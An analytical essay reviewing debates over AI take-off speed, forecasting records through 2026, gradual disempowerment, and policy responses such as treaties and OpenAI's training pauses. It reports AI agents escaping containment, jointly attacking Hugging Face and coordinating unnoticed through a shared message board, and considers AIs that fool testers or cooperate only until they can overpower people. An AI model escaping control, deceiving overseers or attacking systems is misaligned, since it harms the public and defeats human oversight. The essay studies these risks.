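When LessWrong users revisited *AGI Ruin* in 2026, they disagreed about whether the sudden jump had ever been a prediction. One had called the seed-AI story completely implausible in about 2018, and said that anyone who relied on MIRI's writings would have made bad forecasts. People now replied that the story was only something MIRI hadn't ruled out, and this user wasn't sure whether to believe them. Another pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI as a global risk, which takes no firm position on the speed of take-off but insists on preparing for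 the fastest plausible case.

Both sides can find support in what Yudkowsky wrote that year. In the paper he treated a sudden jump as a possibility, but in the debate with Hanson he called it likely, so it's fair to count it as a prediction. He gave no date, though, so it could still happen.

*AGI Ruin* has a similar problem. Yudkowsky expected many safety problems to appear at once after a sharp gain in capability. No such gain had come by the spring of 2026, even though companies were using AI heavily in their research. But he was writing about "powerful" AI, and a defender can always say that today's models aren't powerful enough to count. He usually answers critics with a variant of his Kasparov argument, that one can know where a rocket will land without predicting its path. That argument is less persuasive here because Christiano correctly predicted much of how AI would develop and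 disagreed with him about the outcome.

One LessWrong commenter argued that the danger could jump even if ability didn't. Suppose an AI needs a score of zero to fool its testers, and it climbs from −50 by one point a month. The testers would find nothing wrong for about four years, then lose control after an ordinary upgrade. Years of smooth progress are weak evidence against this kind of jump. The clumsy escapes of 2026 are better evidence, since they suggest that at least some dangerous abilities are visible before they work well.

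### Aaronson's decade and century

In 2022, Aaronson expected take-off to last a decade or more and thought that poor interfaces with the physical world would severely limit AI for at least a century. When a reader asked whether this came from his work on computational complexity, he said it didn't. He thought it would be extraordinary if anyone could forecast the whole future of civilisation from one technological advance, and he knew of no case where somebody had. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about the end of the world, but it doesn't particularly support a ten-year take-off over a two-year one.

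Neither forecast has failed yet. The ten years in one forecast begin when AI reaches roughly human level, and even if that had happened in 2022, six would remain. The century in the other forecast has barely started.

Aaronson's own attitude has changed most. In February, Aaronson (2026) announced that he was hosting Soares in Austin for a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but didn't say in the announcement what he now thought about take-off. By September he was much less reserved. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say it was wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge suddenly from some hacker's basement without warning. They said that if AI were going to take over, the time to panic would be when people saw the first signs, such as agents breaking out of containment, conspiring to hack websites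 and solving famous mathematical problems.

All of these things have now happened, and Aaronson took them as a reason to panic. But the sceptics were right about the order of events, since the warnings came first and the systems came from some of the most closely watched companies in the world. On this point Aaronson's record is better than his apology to Yudkowsky suggests. The sceptics didn't say how long the warnings would last, though, and several of them arrived within one summer.

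In 2023, Aaronson found it entirely plausible that AI would transform civilisation through tools no more capable of plotting against people than Windows 11. That is much harder to believe now that hundreds of agents have cooperated to attack Hugging Face.

In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he was sure some would follow once people understood the ideas. He also wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to pace their progress and work out alignment.

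Aaronson wrote in September that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, but that he still unloaded the dishwasher. This fits his remark to Kokotajlo in 2022 that physical work is harder to automate. So his claim about physical limits has held up better than his claim about a decade, although four years is a very short time in which to test a claim about a century.

### Who underestimated progress?

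Aaronson wasn't the only one surprised. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than there was. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who took what these leaders promised within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

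| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
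| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their forecast was almost three decades too late, for something that happened less than two years after the survey. Todd didn't do much better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

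Todd gave two reasons for his inaccurate forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also underestimated how much steady growth adds to a higher percentage score. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% takes it to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

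His remedy was to trust the recent trend, which wouldn't have helped if AI progress had suddenly jumped above it. So the general failure to foresee AI's progress doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right about a jump. In some respects it supports Christiano, because people who expected the smooth trend in recent models to continue predicted better than those who expected it to level off.

Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would let AI complete eight-hour software tasks about half the time by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened. Progress had sped up by roughly half, without any very large jumps. The length of task that AI could complete in METR's tests was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

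Progress soon sped up again. In January 2026, when the best model could do five-hour tasks about half the time, Cotra guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model less than two months later, and that Cotra already thought her forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, so the rise may have been smaller than it looked. Even so, somebody who had accepted Greenblatt's faster trend in 2025 would probably have been too cautious a few months later.

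Forecasts about the economy did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Revenue beat most expectations, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. The same people who were years off on mathematics were about right on GDP, which is what the Reform camp would expect if capability takes time to turn into power. However, a software explosion inside an AI company needn't affect GDP much before it finishes.

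### Christiano's shorter timescale

Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual take-off in 2018, when he argued that weaker versions of a powerful AI would change the world before the powerful one arrived. His reply to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, was more specific. He expected developers to train AI on huge numbers of short tasks, and he expected AI to speed up work such as software engineering early on. He also thought the first big contributions to science would come from people working closely with AI that used tools. This is a good description of AI in 2025 and early 2026.

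Christiano did less well on mathematics. In early 2022 he and Yudkowsky recorded the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Both men had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky's estimate was at least twice Christiano's, so he deserves some credit. But the bet was about how early AI would reach a certain level, and one contest is little evidence about a leap to superintelligence.

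Christiano has since changed his view considerably. Earlier in 2026, a LessWrong commenter who had just spoken to him reported that he gave only a 40% chance to a slow take-off by his own economic test. In November he gave Patel the one-in-three estimate. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

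The one-in-three estimate says a lot about how fast he thinks a take-off could be. In October, according to METR, Anthropic's AI still couldn't do the most important parts of training a model by itself. If human level is still ahead, two things have to happen within the year:

P(superintelligence within a year) = P(AI reaches human level in time) × P(it then gets far beyond that level before the year ends)

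If the two probabilities multiply to one-third, each must be at least one-third. For instance, if Christiano gave AI an even chance of reaching human level in time, he would be giving it a two-thirds chance of then advancing far beyond that level in the few months left. He must therefore take the speed claim seriously, at least for a take-off that begins soon.

He still seems to hold his main argument from 2018, since each model leading up to the explosion he describes could be only a little better than the one before. But he has largely given up the timescale. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2029. For the take-off to count as slow by his economic test, output would also have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grows by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. That is hard to imagine, given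 how little AI has affected GDP so far.

The test could still come out "slow" if the physical economy lagged far behind the software. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 but factories and power stations took years to build, world output might double between 2028 and 2031, and double in a single year only after that. This would be a slow take-off by Christiano's test, though it could be FOOM by Aaronson's rule. Christiano still expects the same kind of progress as before, but in so little time that "slow" is a misleading word for it.

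### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several other forecasters to change their minds within weeks. Few changed theirs as much as the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the take-off would start later and last longer, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is about a year and a half, which is too long to count as FOOM under Aaronson's rule and much shorter than the decade he expected.

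The group's forecasts kept changing during 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the estimates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and said their methods had improved and they felt somewhat more confident.

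A much bigger change came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast about AI research is mainly about when such AI arrives, while the broader one also requires AI to get from research to virtually everything else within months.

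The group took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. In its August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. To update the forecast, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In these, the superhuman researcher typically arrives in February 2027.

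This method is risky because a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened may be wrong, and its few surviving simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods used much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

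Others drew weaker conclusions from the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He suspected that many people were reacting late to what AI companies had been saying for months, and he worried that some now expected superintelligence in 2027.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to extending conclusions about AI research to other fields. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI could automate AI research, but think it would then have to wait for data from those other fields. METR's report gives people who already held this view no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, since METR had ruled out only growth in the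 computing power used for training.

Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, have the same disagreement, which they discussed with Patel in late November. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20%. Both meant an explosion driven by the software feedback loop, which might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil said the evidence didn't justify much confidence that the loop would run that far. Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to take over AI research completely in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

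The disagreement about speed therefore leads to very different dates. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for AI that can do all human work is 2040. If the loop is weak, AI has to gain many abilities through ordinary progress, which takes years even after it becomes a very good AI researcher.

If the explosion happens before 2029, Kokotajlo will have given it at least two and a half times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Either outcome would be useful evidence but not proof, and someone with strong reasons for either view could reasonably keep it.

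Erdil's expectations for 2027 are easier to check. He thinks AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. Erdil doesn't expect full automation until 2040, but if he is right about the robots, Aaronson's century of severe physical limits will start to look doubtful.

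## Would a gradual take-off be safer?

People may have only months between AI that rivals the best researchers and AI that far exceeds them if Kokotajlo is right, or many years if Erdil is. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Engineers seldom get anything complicated right the first time. Flying, for example, became safe because investigators studied decades of crashes.

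OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long one round of failure and repair takes. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it announced new safeguards in August, and another model got out in September. At about two months a round, a ten-year take-off would allow 60 rounds, a one-year take-off six, and a week-long one none. So people who expect a decade can reasonably plan to learn as they go, while anyone who expects the take-off to last a week will want to stop before it starts.

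Even a ten-year take-off includes a first critical try, since at some point an AI could win for the first time. In a gradual take-off, this AI would differ only a little from the last one that people could have stopped, so lessons from the earlier one are more likely to apply. But they may not apply if the earlier AI behaved well only because it couldn't yet win. Kokotajlo asked Aaronson how studying the failures of an image generator would show which methods work on an agent that might be deceiving its makers. Aaronson answered that researchers had already learned things nobody had known in advance. For example, they could train a language model to lie and then find something like its "true beliefs" by looking inside it.

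People also have to notice the failures. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. There was a visible warning, as Aaronson would have predicted, but one of the world's best-funded AI companies missed it for months.

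### Handing over control step by step

Kosoy's gradual handover ends with an AI civilisation running the machinery people need to survive. It could be as deadly as a sudden take-off. She expected people to easily find quick fixes for accidents along the way, because an AI that can't yet overpower humans has good reason to cooperate with them.

An AI that cooperated only because it had to would be a serious problem for the plan to learn from failures. Every successful repair would look like evidence that people knew how to control AI, but would reveal very little about what the AI would do later.

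People have been quick to hand work over to AI. AI Futures Project cited a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also noted press reports in April 2025 that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on different countries. Using AI for a draft is far from giving up control, and a lawyer who submits invented cases still has to answer to a judge. But the judge has to be able to check the work, and that becomes more difficult as AI improves.

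The first part of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar decline. AI becomes extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force that trains a system to reduce reported crime might get fewer reports instead of less crime. An investor's wealth might grow on paper while their real control over it shrinks. The figures keep improving, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything the figures don't measure.

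The second part of Christiano's essay is closer to Kosoy's scenario. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to gain it. Such systems could spread through the economy and behave properly for years. A war, natural disaster or other shock could then make many of them fail or turn on people at once, when too much depends on them for people to recover.

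Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. They think governments and companies have served people tolerably well partly because these institutions needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a government that impoverished its citizens would soon lose most of its income. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens. Those companies could also use their money to win laws that favoured further automation.

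Some readers find this evasive. In *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not lead*, a forum discussion, one participant complained of a "bait and switch" in which people who doubt the intelligence explosion hear about small problems that society can handle as it handles other technologies. That is a reasonable description of invented legal citations, but it fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument less well, because the normal ways of handling a harmful technology include strikes, boycotts and elections. Strikes and boycotts work only while somebody needs the people taking part, and elections work only while the people who command the police respect the result.

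Another objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners have no labour to withdraw, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Many oil states that lacked such institutions have rulers who rarely need to consult their citizens. This suggests that people can avoid disempowerment if they secure their rights before they lose their economic importance, which a fast take-off would leave little time to do.

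I would expect people with brilliant and loyal AI advisers to ask how to avoid disaster, and the advisers to give them plenty of warning. But a warning doesn't remove the competition between firms. An adviser might tell a company that everyone would be better off if all firms automated more slowly, but that the company would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone.

By November 2026 the argument was known as "Handoverism". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that many people were accusing Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied at length. Mowshowitz thought the company had no plan. If he is right, the situation is much closer to Kosoy's scenario than a deliberate handover would be.

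### Seeing the danger and failing to agree

Aaronson never claimed that a slow take-off would be safe. In his slow-moving trainwreck, people can see the danger but fail to cooperate against it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander wrote that a slow take-off gives people time to test weaker systems and get governments involved, but the outcome then depends on the usual political and economic competition, with nobody in charge.

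In 2026, many of the people best placed to see the danger spoke up. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing the frontier, meaning deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow down, a much smaller request than asking anyone to slow down.

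A long take-off would also give people more time to harm one another with AI. Aaronson put the chance of human extinction in the next century at one in six or more, and thought bad people using AI were a much more likely cause than AI acting alone. He wrote that humanity "should be so lucky" as to survive until AI acting alone became the greater danger.

How much the extra time matters depends on the risk per year. Kokotajlo's figure for misuse was 5% in a single year. If the danger lasted twenty years at the same rate, the chance of disaster would be

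1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Aaronson must have had a much lower rate in mind. A one-in-six chance over a century averages about 0.2% a year, or slightly under 4% over twenty years. Neither estimate rests on much evidence, and the risk could fall if people used the time to develop better vaccines and more secure software. But if the rate is near Kokotajlo's, a slow take-off is much more dangerous than it sounds unless defences improve quickly.

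In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubted that this was the right discussion to have.

Smith summarised the debate before questioning it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress required more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Patel, on the other side, thought AI research was surprisingly similar to mathematics, where AI had gone from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

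The danger of people deliberately using AI to make deadly pathogens doesn't depend on who wins that debate. Smith and Naam (2026) discussed it in *AI biosecurity*, and Smith considers it the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill people by accident as they reproduce, but a person with AI could design a virus to kill. Smith takes the recent wave of cyberattacks as a sign that plenty of people would be willing to try.

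I think that last step is weak. Most hackers want money, and a pathogen that could kill everyone would also threaten its maker. But a few exceptions would be enough, and they wouldn't need a superintelligence. So Smith's question is a useful correction to the idea that everything depends on take-off speed. Speed still affects how long people have to prepare, including for the attacks he fears.

### What each side wants to do

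Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race by treaty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose putting all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban the publication of research on more efficient AI, since it would let people do more with fewer chips, and have governments use force to uphold the treaty if necessary. If nobody can tell which step will be fatal, it makes sense to stop well short of it. But if take-off is slow and superintelligence has limited power, the world would be giving up a great deal and risking war to prevent something it could have handled with milder measures.

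The pivotal act is an older Orthodox idea. Kokotajlo told Aaronson that the version based on worldwide surveillance resembled what governments already do about secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes. In his gentler example, a limited AI helps copy the minds of alignment researchers onto computers so they can think faster. But he wanted people to drop the term because it gave them an excuse to build more capable AI, on the grounds that they would use it for good.

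Aaronson thought people knew too little about what a useful pivotal act would involve for the idea to help. He said that before doing anything unilateral that he couldn't defend to the public, he would remind himself about 500 times that he was "running on corrupted hardware", Yudkowsky's phrase for the way human minds justify whatever suits them. A treaty avoids much of this objection because governments would have to argue for it openly. It also needs public support, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for general readers. Aaronson's old contrast about public outreach therefore no longer fits them well.

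Reformers put more faith in work on existing systems. Isaac Grosof, commenting on Aaronson's post, wanted safety techniques to become standard across the industry before dangerous systems arrived. Aaronson also wanted research that ordinary computer scientists would recognise as correct and interesting, because communities that break away from mainstream science tend to do badly. This approach needs time. Kokotajlo expected the public to be furious once it understood what AI companies were doing, but thought it would find out too late.

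Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* argued against trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build, and they concentrate power in a small number of companies whose failures could then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen, such as by finding and fixing software flaws. This work is slow, and thousands of flaws found by AI were still waiting for repair in 2026. Resilience is well suited to defending against hackers and terrorists, but a society that had already handed control of its machinery to AI would find it much harder to recover.

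In his interview with Patel, Christiano proposed a narrower measure than a halt, in which AI companies would pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The companies could not then slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong, because somebody else would carry on. Mowshowitz described the proposed pause as also lasting until alignment is ready. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

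In Cotra's illustration of Anthropic's speed-up, software now supplies three of every four units of progress, so a pause that stopped all software progress would leave AI improving at a quarter of its present pace and half its pace before the speed-up. Companies would go on collecting chips, however, and their researchers could run many more experiments when the pause ended. The pause would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether researchers have stopped thinking about better algorithms.

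### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has tried slowing down twice, both times after its models had got out of closed environments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its forthcoming model Astra. It promised more secure research environments, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more alignment research. Axios described the measure as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

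By 11 September, Astra was on sale. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui also reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about a possible voluntary pause with rival companies. Nine days later another model got out, and OpenAI began its second pause, which lasted until 1 October.

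The two pauses, about 25 days in total, show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice, which many people had doubted. But a short pause guarantees little, since the second escape came about a month after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards. Both pauses followed a failure. Reformers expect people to learn this way, but the Orthodox say nobody will be able to do so after the failure that matters.

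The second pause did lead to stricter rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wanted these to develop into safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that AI developers could not yet make theirs as rigorous.

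A company that pauses alone may fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed thresholds that would apply to every developer. At each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. The first check would measure how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and how a company would pass.

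One measure OpenAI suggested is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower figures. Perplexity is fairly easy to compute, but companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way. It can also miss important gains in ability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction. OpenAI would therefore combine it with other tests. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone get every leading developer to agree on a method.

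### Measures both camps can support

Several measures would help whichever camp is right about speed.

| Measure | Use in a sudden take-off | Use in a gradual take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | A company can stop without a thief carrying on | Fewer criminals and hostile states get dangerous models |
| Independent measurement of AI progress | Governments hear about an acceleration while they can still act | Researchers can see which safeguards are falling behind |
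| Ways to verify limits on chips and training | Countries can enforce a halt | Rivals can slow down together when a problem appears |
| Faster software repair and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | An escaped AI has fewer easy routes to power | People have fewer ways to misuse AI over many years |
| Rehearsed plans for shutting systems down | Officials lose less time deciding what to do | Essential services can keep running without AI |

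Much of this already has support outside both camps. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a strategy from the research organisation RAND, which recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. The strategy includes safety research, emergency plans, technology for verifying agreements and better knowledge of who has computing power. RAND also wants the United States to secure a geopolitical advantage, which could make a rival less willing to sign those agreements.

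Defence against misuse has moved fastest. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It urged governments to require AI developers and users to secure their systems, and to deal with old problems such as underfunded software maintenance. These proposals are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, though OpenAI expects far more powerful AI than they do. Mowshowitz noted in November that the United States now had a national policy on screening orders for genetic material.

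The camps would still disagree about when to slow down. Yudkowsky would do it at once. A Reformer would first want evidence of a particular danger, and would have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough, because a company in a race will always have reasons to wait for more.
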